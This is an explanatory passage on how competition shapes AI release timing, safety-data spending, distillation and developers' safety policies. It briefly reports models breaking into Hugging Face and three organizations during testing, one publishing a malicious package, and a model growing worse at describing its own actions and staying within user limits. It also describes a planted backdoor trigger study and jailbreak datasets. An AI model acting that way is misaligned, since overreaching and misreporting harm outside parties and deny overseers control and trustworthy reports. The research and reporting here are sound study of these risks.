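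The firms in the model are also very sensitive to risk, but real decision-makers may not be. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk. Their unsafe choices depended much more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. A simplified game is weak evidence about company boards, but executives who behaved this way might release at risk levels where firms in the model would wait.

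### What a head start is worth

The first-mover advantage matters as much as the risk. At *λ* = 57%, both firms wait if the first mover keeps less than 66% of the market. Between 66% and 70%, they may both release or both wait. Above 70%, both release regardless of what they expect the other to do.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early AI developer might keep its lead. Users' questions and corrections help it improve the model, which attracts more users. A better model also helps the developer's programmers build the next one. Customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits and fits into their work. And frontier models are becoming so expensive that a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

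Some of these advantages may be weak. Choi and colleagues cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data matter less when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops improving with more data. Part of *k* may also be a premium for proven safety rather than speed, since the first firm's product has survived a period in public while its rival's may still be unsafe. If so, customers who value a safety record give firms a reason to release early, because a firm can only build that record in public.

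Qi's preliminary draft *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models two firms whose products get better and safer the longer they develop them. In his example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Competition brings the release forward to time 0.38, while a monopolist would wait until 2.40 and the best time for society would be 2.64. Qi sees support for his model in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models within about two weeks, but the timing of actual launches does not establish how large the advantage of releasing first is.

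But his formulas do not predict such a cluster. A firm whose rival releases at 0.38 earns about 0.15 by releasing at the same moment and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so one firm should go early and the other late. Four launches so close together could reflect similar development schedules. They also leave each firm only a short head start.

### When tests improve

With perfectly correlated risks, better tests change the firms' profits only if both wait. If either firm releases, the other learns everything from the result and has no use for its own test. The profits in the table are what each firm earns if both wait.

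| Unsafe products that tests catch | Profit at *λ* = 57% | What the firms do | Profit at *λ* = 63% | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 7.0 | Both release, and both gain from it | 2.4 | One releases and the other waits |
| **75%** | 9.0 | Both release, and both gain from it | 4.7 | Both wait, but releasing together would pay both more |
| **90%** | 16.1 | Both release, but waiting would pay both more | 12.5 | Both wait |
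| **100%** | 21.5 | Either both release or both wait | 18.5 | Both wait |

The first two rows at 63% show free-riding. When tests catch 70% of unsafe products, one firm takes the risk of going first and expects 3.6, while the other waits for the result and expects 7.4, so each would rather wait. When tests catch 75%, neither firm is willing to go first, and each gets 4.7 instead of the 5.5 it would earn if they released together.

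Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but here entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. The public may well gain from the delay. With the 75% test, both firms should wait if the total harm from an unsafe release exceeds the total benefit, to firms and users, of one period with a safe product by more than about 4%. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers would easily exceed that threshold.

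At 57%, the firms still release early when the test improves from 75% to 90%. Early release had suited them both, but with the better test both would be better off waiting, so releasing early becomes a race to the bottom. Better tests may therefore go unused if each firm expects to lose its market while it runs them.

### When the firms' risks are less alike

Suppose instead that the risks are independent, so *ρ* is 0, with *λ* at 60% and tests again catching 90%. Both products are now safe only 16% of the time, compared with 40% when the risks were perfectly correlated. A head start is worth less because a firm with a safe product is less likely to face a safe rival. The value of waiting also rises, because a firm that holds back gets the whole market if its rival fails. Both firms wait, since each earns more by waiting whatever the other does. If the rival releases, a firm earns 23.1 by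 waiting and 22.0 by releasing. If the rival waits, the firm earns 26.2 by waiting and 16.3 by releasing.

Similar technology raises *ρ*, which makes a race to the bottom more likely. Once *ρ* exceeds 0.12, the firms may again release together because each fears missing out. At *λ* = 57%, this can happen even when their risks are independent, and above *ρ* = 0.44 both firms release regardless of what they expect of each other.

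But it also makes free-riding more attractive, because one firm's release reveals more about the other's product. At *λ* = 60%, a firm with a clean test would still release after its rival's disaster if *ρ* were below 0.77, but would stay out if *ρ* were higher.

Choi and colleagues map which problem can arise across all values of *ρ* and *β*. If the first mover keeps 80%, and leaving aside races driven only by fear of missing out, a race to the bottom is possible when *λ* is between 50% and 61.5%. Insufficient entry is possible between 61.5% and 73.2%. Above 73.2%, neither firm releases early, whether they decide separately or together.

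### A rival's scandal as a warning

OpenAI's plan for an erotic "adult mode" in ChatGPT is a partial example of a developer learning from a rival's release. OpenAI announced the feature in October 2025 for release that December, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it in March. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investors were alarmed by the illegal sexual material that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced. OpenAI could learn from the scandal that followed xAI's release without going through one itself.

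The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several reasons besides Grok. OpenAI's engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios, and its system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachment, and some investors saw little to gain from the feature. The first postponement came before Grok's scandal in January 2026. In the model's terms, OpenAI had bad results from its own tests as well as a warning from a rival's release.

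### If the harm cannot be undone

The model fits fairly well when a chatbot is hosted on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change the chatbot or switch it off. Even then, withdrawing an image generator does not remove the pictures people have already copied. The model fits downloadable AI models much less well, since a developer cannot recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the choice between hosted and downloadable models also affects which rules anyone can enforce.

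In the example, if an unsafe product cost its maker the same amount again in the second period, early release would be unprofitable at any risk above 50%. If both firms released together at a 57% risk, each would get −14. So irreversible harm should make firms more cautious, but only if they have to pay for it. A developer that can't track its model after others download it may never pay for most of the harm.

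Free-riding also requires the waiting firm to survive its rival's failure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so a firm cannot safely let its rival test the market. A firm can therefore learn from a rival's scandal or security failure, but not from a catastrophe that would destroy the industry.

### If release does not reveal the danger

In the model, one period on the market shows for certain whether a product is safe. Choi and colleagues suggest that their framework also applies to autonomous vehicles. This assumption fits them well because crashes are visible and a company can take its cars off the road. Some chatbot harms are much harder to recognize. The Next Web reported that by March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Even when such a death becomes known, it can be hard to establish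 what part the chatbot played.

Rare misuse fits the model even less well. If one user in a hundred million would use a chatbot to build a weapon, a first year without incident is only weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. A rival that took that year as proof of safety and released a similar chatbot would be taking the same risk.

The model also assumes that testing before release harms nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations, and that one model had published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan,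 2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the organizations had not noticed them.

These incidents support the assumption that developers share risks and learn from each other's failures. But the harm happened during testing, and Anthropic took up to three months to discover it.

### Options between testing and release

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can detect a danger but cannot fix it. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra partly fits this, because a bad test result stopped a release, as the model predicts. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the AI "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. 吕 (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, reported that it had become worse at describing its own actions accurately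 and at staying within the limits users had set. A developer can work on these faults, whereas a failed test in Choi and colleagues' model rules the product out for good. Being able to fix faults makes waiting more valuable than in the example.

Developers can also release a model to some people before others. In Qi's model, a limited release lets a firm learn about the risks while exposing fewer people to them, but a larger first-mover advantage shortens this stage. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) consider models that help both attackers and defenders. They find that giving defenders access first creates a protective gap, which the developer must weigh against the drawbacks of delaying the full release. Unlike either option in Choi and colleagues' model, this kind of early access lets other people prepare for the product.

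### With more than two firms

AI has more than two leading developers, which could make release earlier or later. In Qi's model, more firms mean earlier release because the followers have to share what the first mover leaves. A third firm would move the release in his example from 0.38 to about 0.17. But Qi's firms learn nothing from each other's releases. If the firms' risks are strongly correlated, every other developer can learn from one release, so adding firms also adds free-riders who would rather wait. Choi and colleagues solve only the two-firm case, so it is unclear whether this extra free-riding would outweigh the stronger pressure to be first.

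## Who pays for safety data

A firm can learn from a rival's release at no cost if it holds back its own product, but finding dangers before anyone gets hurt requires safety data, which costs money. The company that makes an AI model and the companies that build products with it share this cost. Universities and rival developers also cover some of it, because they publish data and methods that anyone can use. A recent economic model suggests that competing product companies may spend more on safety data than would maximise their industry's profits, while the AI model's maker may spend too little. A firm can't reliably avoid the expense by copying a rival's model, because the copy often keeps only some of the original's safety.

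### How developers collect safety data and what they cost

In human labelling, people read and judge a model's answers. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators sorted 3,000 answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Some answers went to several annotators, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Agreement between GPT-4o's judgements and the human ones was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

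Adversarial testing supplies harder cases. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) put harmful requests from 31 public red-teaming datasets into 257 public jailbreak templates, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing. They also used model-generated examples. Claude rewrote each request as a real person might type it and added a harmless version that kept most of the words. One pair matched a request about printing passable "twenty pound notes" with one about "stage money". Such pairs keep a classifier from reacting only to alarming words.

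Language models have made simple labels cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared crowdworkers with GPT-5.2 at labelling German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The crowdworkers cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 cost $28 for almost 26,000, or about a tenth of a cent each. Classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. This worked only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers, and Hakimi and colleagues still needed human labels to tell which classifiers were better.

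The saving from using a model instead of people to label data depends on the model and the task. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) puts the cost of marking false claims in a set of model answers at $535 with GPT-4o, against roughly $3,000 for a comparable set labelled by people. For labelling sentiment in text, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost of 36 cents per example with the expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, not far below the 41 pence for labels from three crowdworkers. A model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost a quarter of a cent per example.

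Even at 8.3 cents each, a million labels would cost $83,000, very little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. So if developers underspend on safety data, the price of simple labels is probably not the reason. Labelers charge far more if they have the expertise to tell whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. Someone also has to find a failure before anyone can label it.

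Safety data can also make a product less useful. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three open models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The models then refused 27.7% of harmless prompts on average, up from 20.5%.

### Why more data bring less and less

Wu and Wei measured how much additional labels improve safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag problems. They trained the probes on 32 to a million labels. In one task, the probe had to tell true statements from false ones. Its error is the chance that it ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order, so a probe that has learned nothing has an error of 50%.

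On a small model with half a billion parameters, the error levelled off at about 18%, and it took 8,200 labels to get halfway there. The fitted curve is

error = 18% + 32% × 8,200/(8,200 + number of labels).

The first 8,200 labels reduce the error from 50% to 34%. Increasing the number to 82,000 reduces it to 21%, and another tenfold increase, to 820,000, reduces it by less than 3 points more. At the crowdworkers' price, the first 8,200 labels would cost about $680, and the 738,000 added in the last step would cost about $61,000. The error stays above 18% however many labels are added, unless the model is larger. With 72 billion parameters, the error levelled off at 5.6%, and 240 labels were enough to get halfway there.

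Using better training data can improve safety more than using more data. Guan and colleagues attacked a small model with prompts designed to suppress refusals, and the attack worked about 35% of the time. Training on 100 pairs of answers hardly changed this. Training on 10,000 pairs lowered the success rate to 19.8%, and training on all 63,094 lowered it to 9.9%. Training on a filtered set of only 5,406 pairs, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer, lowered it to 0.3%.

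Protecting a larger model may still take more computing power in total. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on text classifiers and found that the computing power needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with model size to the power of 0.6. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much. The cost of training the model itself grows faster, so this kind of safety training should take up a shrinking share of a developer's budget.

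### A provider and the firms that build on its model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses diminishing returns to work out who buys safety data. It considers a single provider of a general AI model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's. But the provider can charge more for a safer model, so it still has a reason to collect safety data.

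The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Each company takes the earlier decisions as given and anticipates the later ones. A firm's cost per unit of output, including the cost of accidents, is

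*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

The expression in the first brackets is the effective amount of safety data. The symbols mean:

- ***a***: the cost per unit if the model had unlimited safety data. It includes accidents that data cannot prevent.
- ***b***: the size of the accident cost that data can reduce.
- ***k***: the number of examples the firm collects itself.
- ***n***: the provider's data. Tsoy counts from 1 instead of 0, to allow for the safety a model has without extra work.
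- ***ρ***: how well the provider's general data carry over to the firm's task, between 0 and 1. At 0.5, it takes 2,500 of the provider's examples to do the work of 50 of the firm's own.
- ***β***: how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. At 1, twice the effective data means half the reducible cost.

Wu and Wei's probes give this formula some support. The probes' error also falls towards a floor, which corresponds to *a*. Once labels are plentiful, doubling them roughly halves the error above that floor for one type of probe, as it would with a *β* of 1. For a simpler type, *β* would be about 0.6. This is only a rough check, because a probe's errors differ from a travel agency's accidents.

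Two more numbers determine how much data the firm buys. Each example costs it *λ*, and *A* is the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by one. The firm keeps collecting until one more example would save less than *λ*. This gives it a target for effective data,

*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)),

and it buys whatever the provider has not already supplied:

*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*).

Suppose that *β* = 1, *bA* = 10,000, *λ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5. The target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100. For now, take the provider's data as given:

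| Provider's data (*n*) | What they are worth to the firm | Examples the firm adds | Effective total | Firm's accident cost | Firm's data cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (no extra work)** | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| **2,500** | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| **40,000** | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 0 |

The provider's first 2,500 examples save the firm 49 on data but do not make the product any safer, because the firm still stops at 100. The provider improves safety only once it has more than 10,000 examples, and by then the firm collects none. This is free-riding within a supply chain, although the firm pays the provider for some of the benefit through its fee.

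### Who spends too much and who too little

The first of Tsoy's two main results is that competition generally makes downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The firm gains from these sales, but the industry doesn't, because the rivals lose them.

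To put numbers on this, suppose that two firms have the target of 100 and sell products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable. Then let ten firms share the same market. These are the amounts of effective data per firm, if the provider does no extra work:

| | What firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two firms** | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| **Ten firms** | 67 | 33 | 65 |

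With ten firms, each collects twice as much safety data as would be best for their joint profit. But each collects a third less than it would with only two firms, because it has fewer sales to protect. So competition pushes safety spending above the level that is best for the industry, and can still leave customers with less safe products.

Market welfare here means profits plus the value customers get from the products. It leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the last column does not show that ten firms are too careful. When Tsoy includes this harm, the best amount of safety data goes up, as long as data can prevent most of the harm.

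The second main result is that the provider may invest too little in data, because it does not get the full benefit. It pays for the data before negotiating fees, and the firms keep part of what they save. Suppose the provider serves the two firms for a flat fee and gets half of each firm's gain. Its data cost a hundredth as much as theirs, which is close to the price gap that Hakimi and colleagues found between model and human labels. The provider then does best with 2,500 examples. Going up to 10,000 would cost it another 75 and save the firms 100 between them, a net gain of 25 for the industry, but the provider would receive only 50 of the savings.

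In this case the provider's underspending only wastes money, because the firms collect the rest of the data themselves and the effective total is 100 either way. Underspending reduces safety when the provider's data are so cheap that the firms collect none of their own. If the provider's data cost 1/1,600 as much as the firms', the provider would collect 40,000 examples, while industry profit would be highest at about 52,000. Effective data would be 200 instead of 229. Firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates its own fee.

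These results apply to ordinary accidents such as bad advice or offensive language. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and has not tested the model against the behaviour of actual companies. The main version also assumes that accidents never directly cost the provider anything, which is unrealistic for companies like OpenAI that sell a chatbot under their own name. Tsoy makes the provider liable in an extension and also studies regulation. More important for corner-cutting, *b* is close to zero if strangers bear the harm and nobody makes the firm pay, so the firm has no reason to collect data.

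The model also assumes that a firm's own training never reduces the safety it gets from the provider, but Guan and colleagues found that it can. A role-play attack worked against their three AI models 2.7% of the time on average after safety training, and 43.6% of the time after further training on 20,000 harmless, everyday instructions. A firm that customises a model in this way could undo much of the safety training its provider paid for without noticing.

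### Newcomers have less reputation to lose

In Tsoy's model, all downstream firms have the same amount to lose from an accident. Real developers have different amounts to lose, because a chatbot that threatens a user makes headlines if it belongs to a famous company but might go unnoticed if it belongs to a start-up. In *Safety versus performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025) study how this difference affects a new developer's chances of entering the market.

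An incumbent and an entrant each label some of their training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest answer. The two answers partly conflict, so a company that labels more of its data for safety gets a less useful model. Each company must keep its safety violations below a threshold to protect its reputation, and the incumbent's threshold is stricter. Users choose whichever model performs better.

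The entrant can label a smaller share of its data for safety, so it gets more performance out of the same number of examples. An entrant with no safety limit needs only a finite amount of data to match an incumbent with unlimited data, because safety labels hold back the incumbent's performance however much data it has. When the incumbent's stock of data is small, the entrant needs just as much. For a range of larger stocks, and with a rate of learning typical of language models, the entrant needs only 8 times as much data when the incumbent's stock grows 16-fold. Beyond that range, it needs hardly any more.

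The entrant quickly loses its advantage if it also comes under scrutiny. If the incumbent has unlimited data, halving the gap between the best performance each company could reach means the entrant needs about 8 times as much data to catch up, or about 15 times as much if the gap was already small.

Jagadeesan and colleagues see a trade-off here. Stricter scrutiny of dominant companies lets more competitors in, but the newcomers get in by being less safe, which may start a race to the bottom. It is unclear how far this would go, because a successful entrant would presumably attract more scrutiny as it grew, and the analysis does not cover what happens after entry. The analysis also assumes that users ignore safety, and the researchers have not tested the result on actual language models. In Tsoy's formula, firms with more at stake also invest more. With *β* = 1, firms in a market four times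 as large would each collect twice as much safety data.

### What rivals can use for free

Downstream firms in Tsoy's model keep their data private, but AI developers and academics publish much of theirs. Wu and Wei's work is one example. Wei works at Anthropic, but the experiments used open models from other developers, including Google and Alibaba. Any developer can now use the results to estimate how many labels its own probes will need. Wu and Wei also relied on dozens of public datasets that other people had paid for.

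The numbers from the supply-chain example also show how free-riding affects published data. Suppose five developers each want 100 examples, and an example is as useful to a rival as to the developer that collected it. If they all keep their data secret, each pays 100 for data and loses 100 to accidents, a total of 200. If they publish everything, they stop once they have 100 examples between them, because no developer gains enough from one more to pay for it alone. Their total costs then average 120 each. If they agreed on the best amount, they would collect 224 examples together, and each developer's total cost would be about 89.

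So free-riding leaves the developers with less data than would be best for them, but they are still much better off than if they had kept everything secret. But the example leaves out competition for customers. Publishing data improves rivals' products, so if customers choose the safer product, a developer may prefer to keep its data secret, even though all five would gain from sharing. A reputation for safety could therefore encourage developers to collect more data and share less of it.

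Shared test results can save rivals even more than shared data. Canale planted a fault that made open models of five sizes misbehave when given a particular trigger. Safety training that targeted the trigger removed the fault with 128 to 256 examples, but training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five sizes. A developer that finds a fault like this and publishes the trigger has done the difficult part for everyone whose models share it. Developers share some results and have occasionally tested each other's models. But finding faults is expensive, and publishing them also shows attackers what to try, so each developer has some reason to leave the search to others or keep its findings to itself.

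### Whether safety survives copying

A rival can also take advantage of a developer's work without the developer's cooperation. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of another model. If the original model's safe behaviour transferred along with its abilities, the company would get the results of expensive safety work almost for free. Experiments suggest that some safe behaviour does transfer, but not reliably.

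The most encouraging results come from researchers who tried to transfer safety. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet the student became safer without learning to refuse such requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) took two small models from different families and trained each on safety data from the other. One model improved by 14.3 points on safety tests. But this kind of training consistently made the models worse at reasoning, and the other model lost 22.6 points.

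A more capable teacher is not always better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. Small teachers also did a lot of damage to students' general usefulness. A student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its usefulness after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

Safety results are mixed when models are trained to copy a teacher model's reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares these distilled models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. Under one attack, the distilled models leaked private information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. But they gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, about twice the others' rate, and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%.

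Copying can even make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the students became easier to jailbreak after the training, probably because they learned what o1-mini's refusals look like without learning how to judge when to refuse. The training may also have damaged the safety they started with.

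A company that distills a rival's model may copy its faults without noticing. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that evaluations of distilled models focus on whether the student model has kept the teacher model's abilities and do not check its safety. It also cites earlier evidence that a teacher can pass on hidden traits through data unrelated to them, so the company could import faults that it would not find by reading the training examples.

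These experiments differ greatly from a company copying a rival's best chatbot. The two models in *ThinkSafe* had fewer than two billion parameters, and a company could collect far more answers, including many refusals. Still, if the results hold at that scale, distillation passes on a model's abilities more reliably than its safety. The copier would have to buy its own safety data or sell a capable but less safe product that was cheap to develop. Copying would then encourage corner-cutting more than it would encourage free-riding on safety work. The original developer would keep a safety advantage, but would earn money from it only if customers could recognise it and were willing to pay for it.

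## What developers have cut, kept and promised under competition

Race models predict that rivalry will shorten testing and lead developers to make their own restraint depend on what their competitors do. The public record strongly supports the prediction about restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included provisions about competitors in their safety policies, and Anthropic has named competition as a reason for dropping a promise to pause. The evidence that rivalry shortens testing is weaker. Companies in close competition have also held models back when doing so put them at a real disadvantage, most clearly in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks.

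A company that names its rivals as the reason for a change gives the most direct evidence that competition caused it, although the company may prefer that reason to a less flattering one. Employees who blame competition are useful witnesses, but reporters usually quote them anonymously. Timing is the weakest evidence, because AI companies release models so often that almost any decision comes within weeks of a rival's launch.

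### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of new models from months to days, a story summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and by other outlets. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had been given less time and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but by April 2025 sometimes had less than a week, which one tester called "reckless".

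These accounts connect the cuts with OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI, but OpenAI did not give that reason. Automation may explain part of the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company's safety framework, revised that same month, combines automated tests with in-depth reviews. The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because GPT-4 was a new generation, while many later models are updates of models the company had already tested.

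Automation saves time on tests that a computer can run and grade, such as how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests. It helps much less with human uplift trials, in which researchers compare what people can do with and without the model. Anthropic supported a long laboratory biology trial of this kind and found that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being assessed. A developer that drops the slow tests will finish sooner but know less about what people can do with its model.

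By 2026 OpenAI's testing had become broader in some respects. Two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered more risks than any other company's, and the institute praised its use of outside testers. But OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Broad internal use before outside testing is complete looks riskier after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which took place during an evaluation.

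### Late and missing system cards

A system card shows outsiders which tests a developer ran and the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and did not publish a model card, a shorter equivalent of a system card, until weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card for it in August.

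The only evidence linking these lapses to competition is their timing, and Google and OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to rivals. A late card may mean that the developer finished its tests but had not written them up, or that it released the model before finishing them. Only releasing the model before finishing the tests is corner-cutting on testing. Failing to publish results is closer to free-riding, since a published card mostly helps customers, researchers and rivals.

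OpenAI promised that its 2026 model Astra would have a system card at launch. The law now also gives developers a reason to publish. In May 2026 OpenAI released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). So better reporting in 2026 does not necessarily mean competitive pressure has eased.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

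OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. When it revised the document in April 2025, it added a provision about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It attached four conditions:

- OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
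- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI expected competitors to affect its safeguards. It does not show that OpenAI has lowered any of them.

There is a serious argument for such a clause. Suppose a filter on OpenAI's model would stop 100 people from getting dangerous instructions. A rival then releases an equally capable model without a filter. If 80 of the 100 switch to the rival, OpenAI's filter costs as much as before but stops only 20 people. Removing it would add relatively little harm, so OpenAI might argue that it had met the condition about overall risk.

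But every other developer could then make the same argument. Each removal would seem to add little to the harm already possible, and eventually no developer might have filters. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective guards against this if OpenAI measures protection honestly. Even so, the least careful company would influence everyone else's safeguards, much as the least careful player determines the risk in Polborn's model.

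Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices at ailabwatch, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. He also credited it with covering the risk that a misaligned model does harm inside the company. But he thought the sections on safeguards were too vague for the framework to be much of a commitment.

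### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

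Anthropic used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable. In the current version (2026), the company lists its recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's explanation follows the same logic as the race models. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. No other change in the record is linked so directly to competition.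 Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation of being left behind.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the 2023 policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The next version, in October 2024, widened this exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones, but that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise.

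Williams and Freund point to a change in Anthropic's starting point that may matter more than the lost promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding future safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had none. Under the new policy, it begins with less demanding safeguards and adds to them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The table lists the three situations in which Anthropic makes a promise about competitors.

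| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model** | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
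| **Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a high bar, meaning roughly that an AI system could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race against even one careless competitor, the situation in which the models predict the strongest temptation to cut corners. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and an April 2026 note on its policy page clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). But a rival deciding whether to slow down can rely less on that freedom than on a promise to pause.

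Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and security against theft of its models. It weakened its plans for future safeguards. For example, a stronger security standard against theft by governments is now only a recommendation to the industry. The company also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead.

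Whether this is a loss for safety depends on what the old promise would have achieved. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think the promise gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous threshold or to argue that the model added little to existing risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Williams and Freund accept that a pause, however unlikely, would have been a powerful warning to governments, and that the promise made releasing an unsafe model more embarrassing. They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

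### Google DeepMind, Meta and the 2026 AI Safety Index

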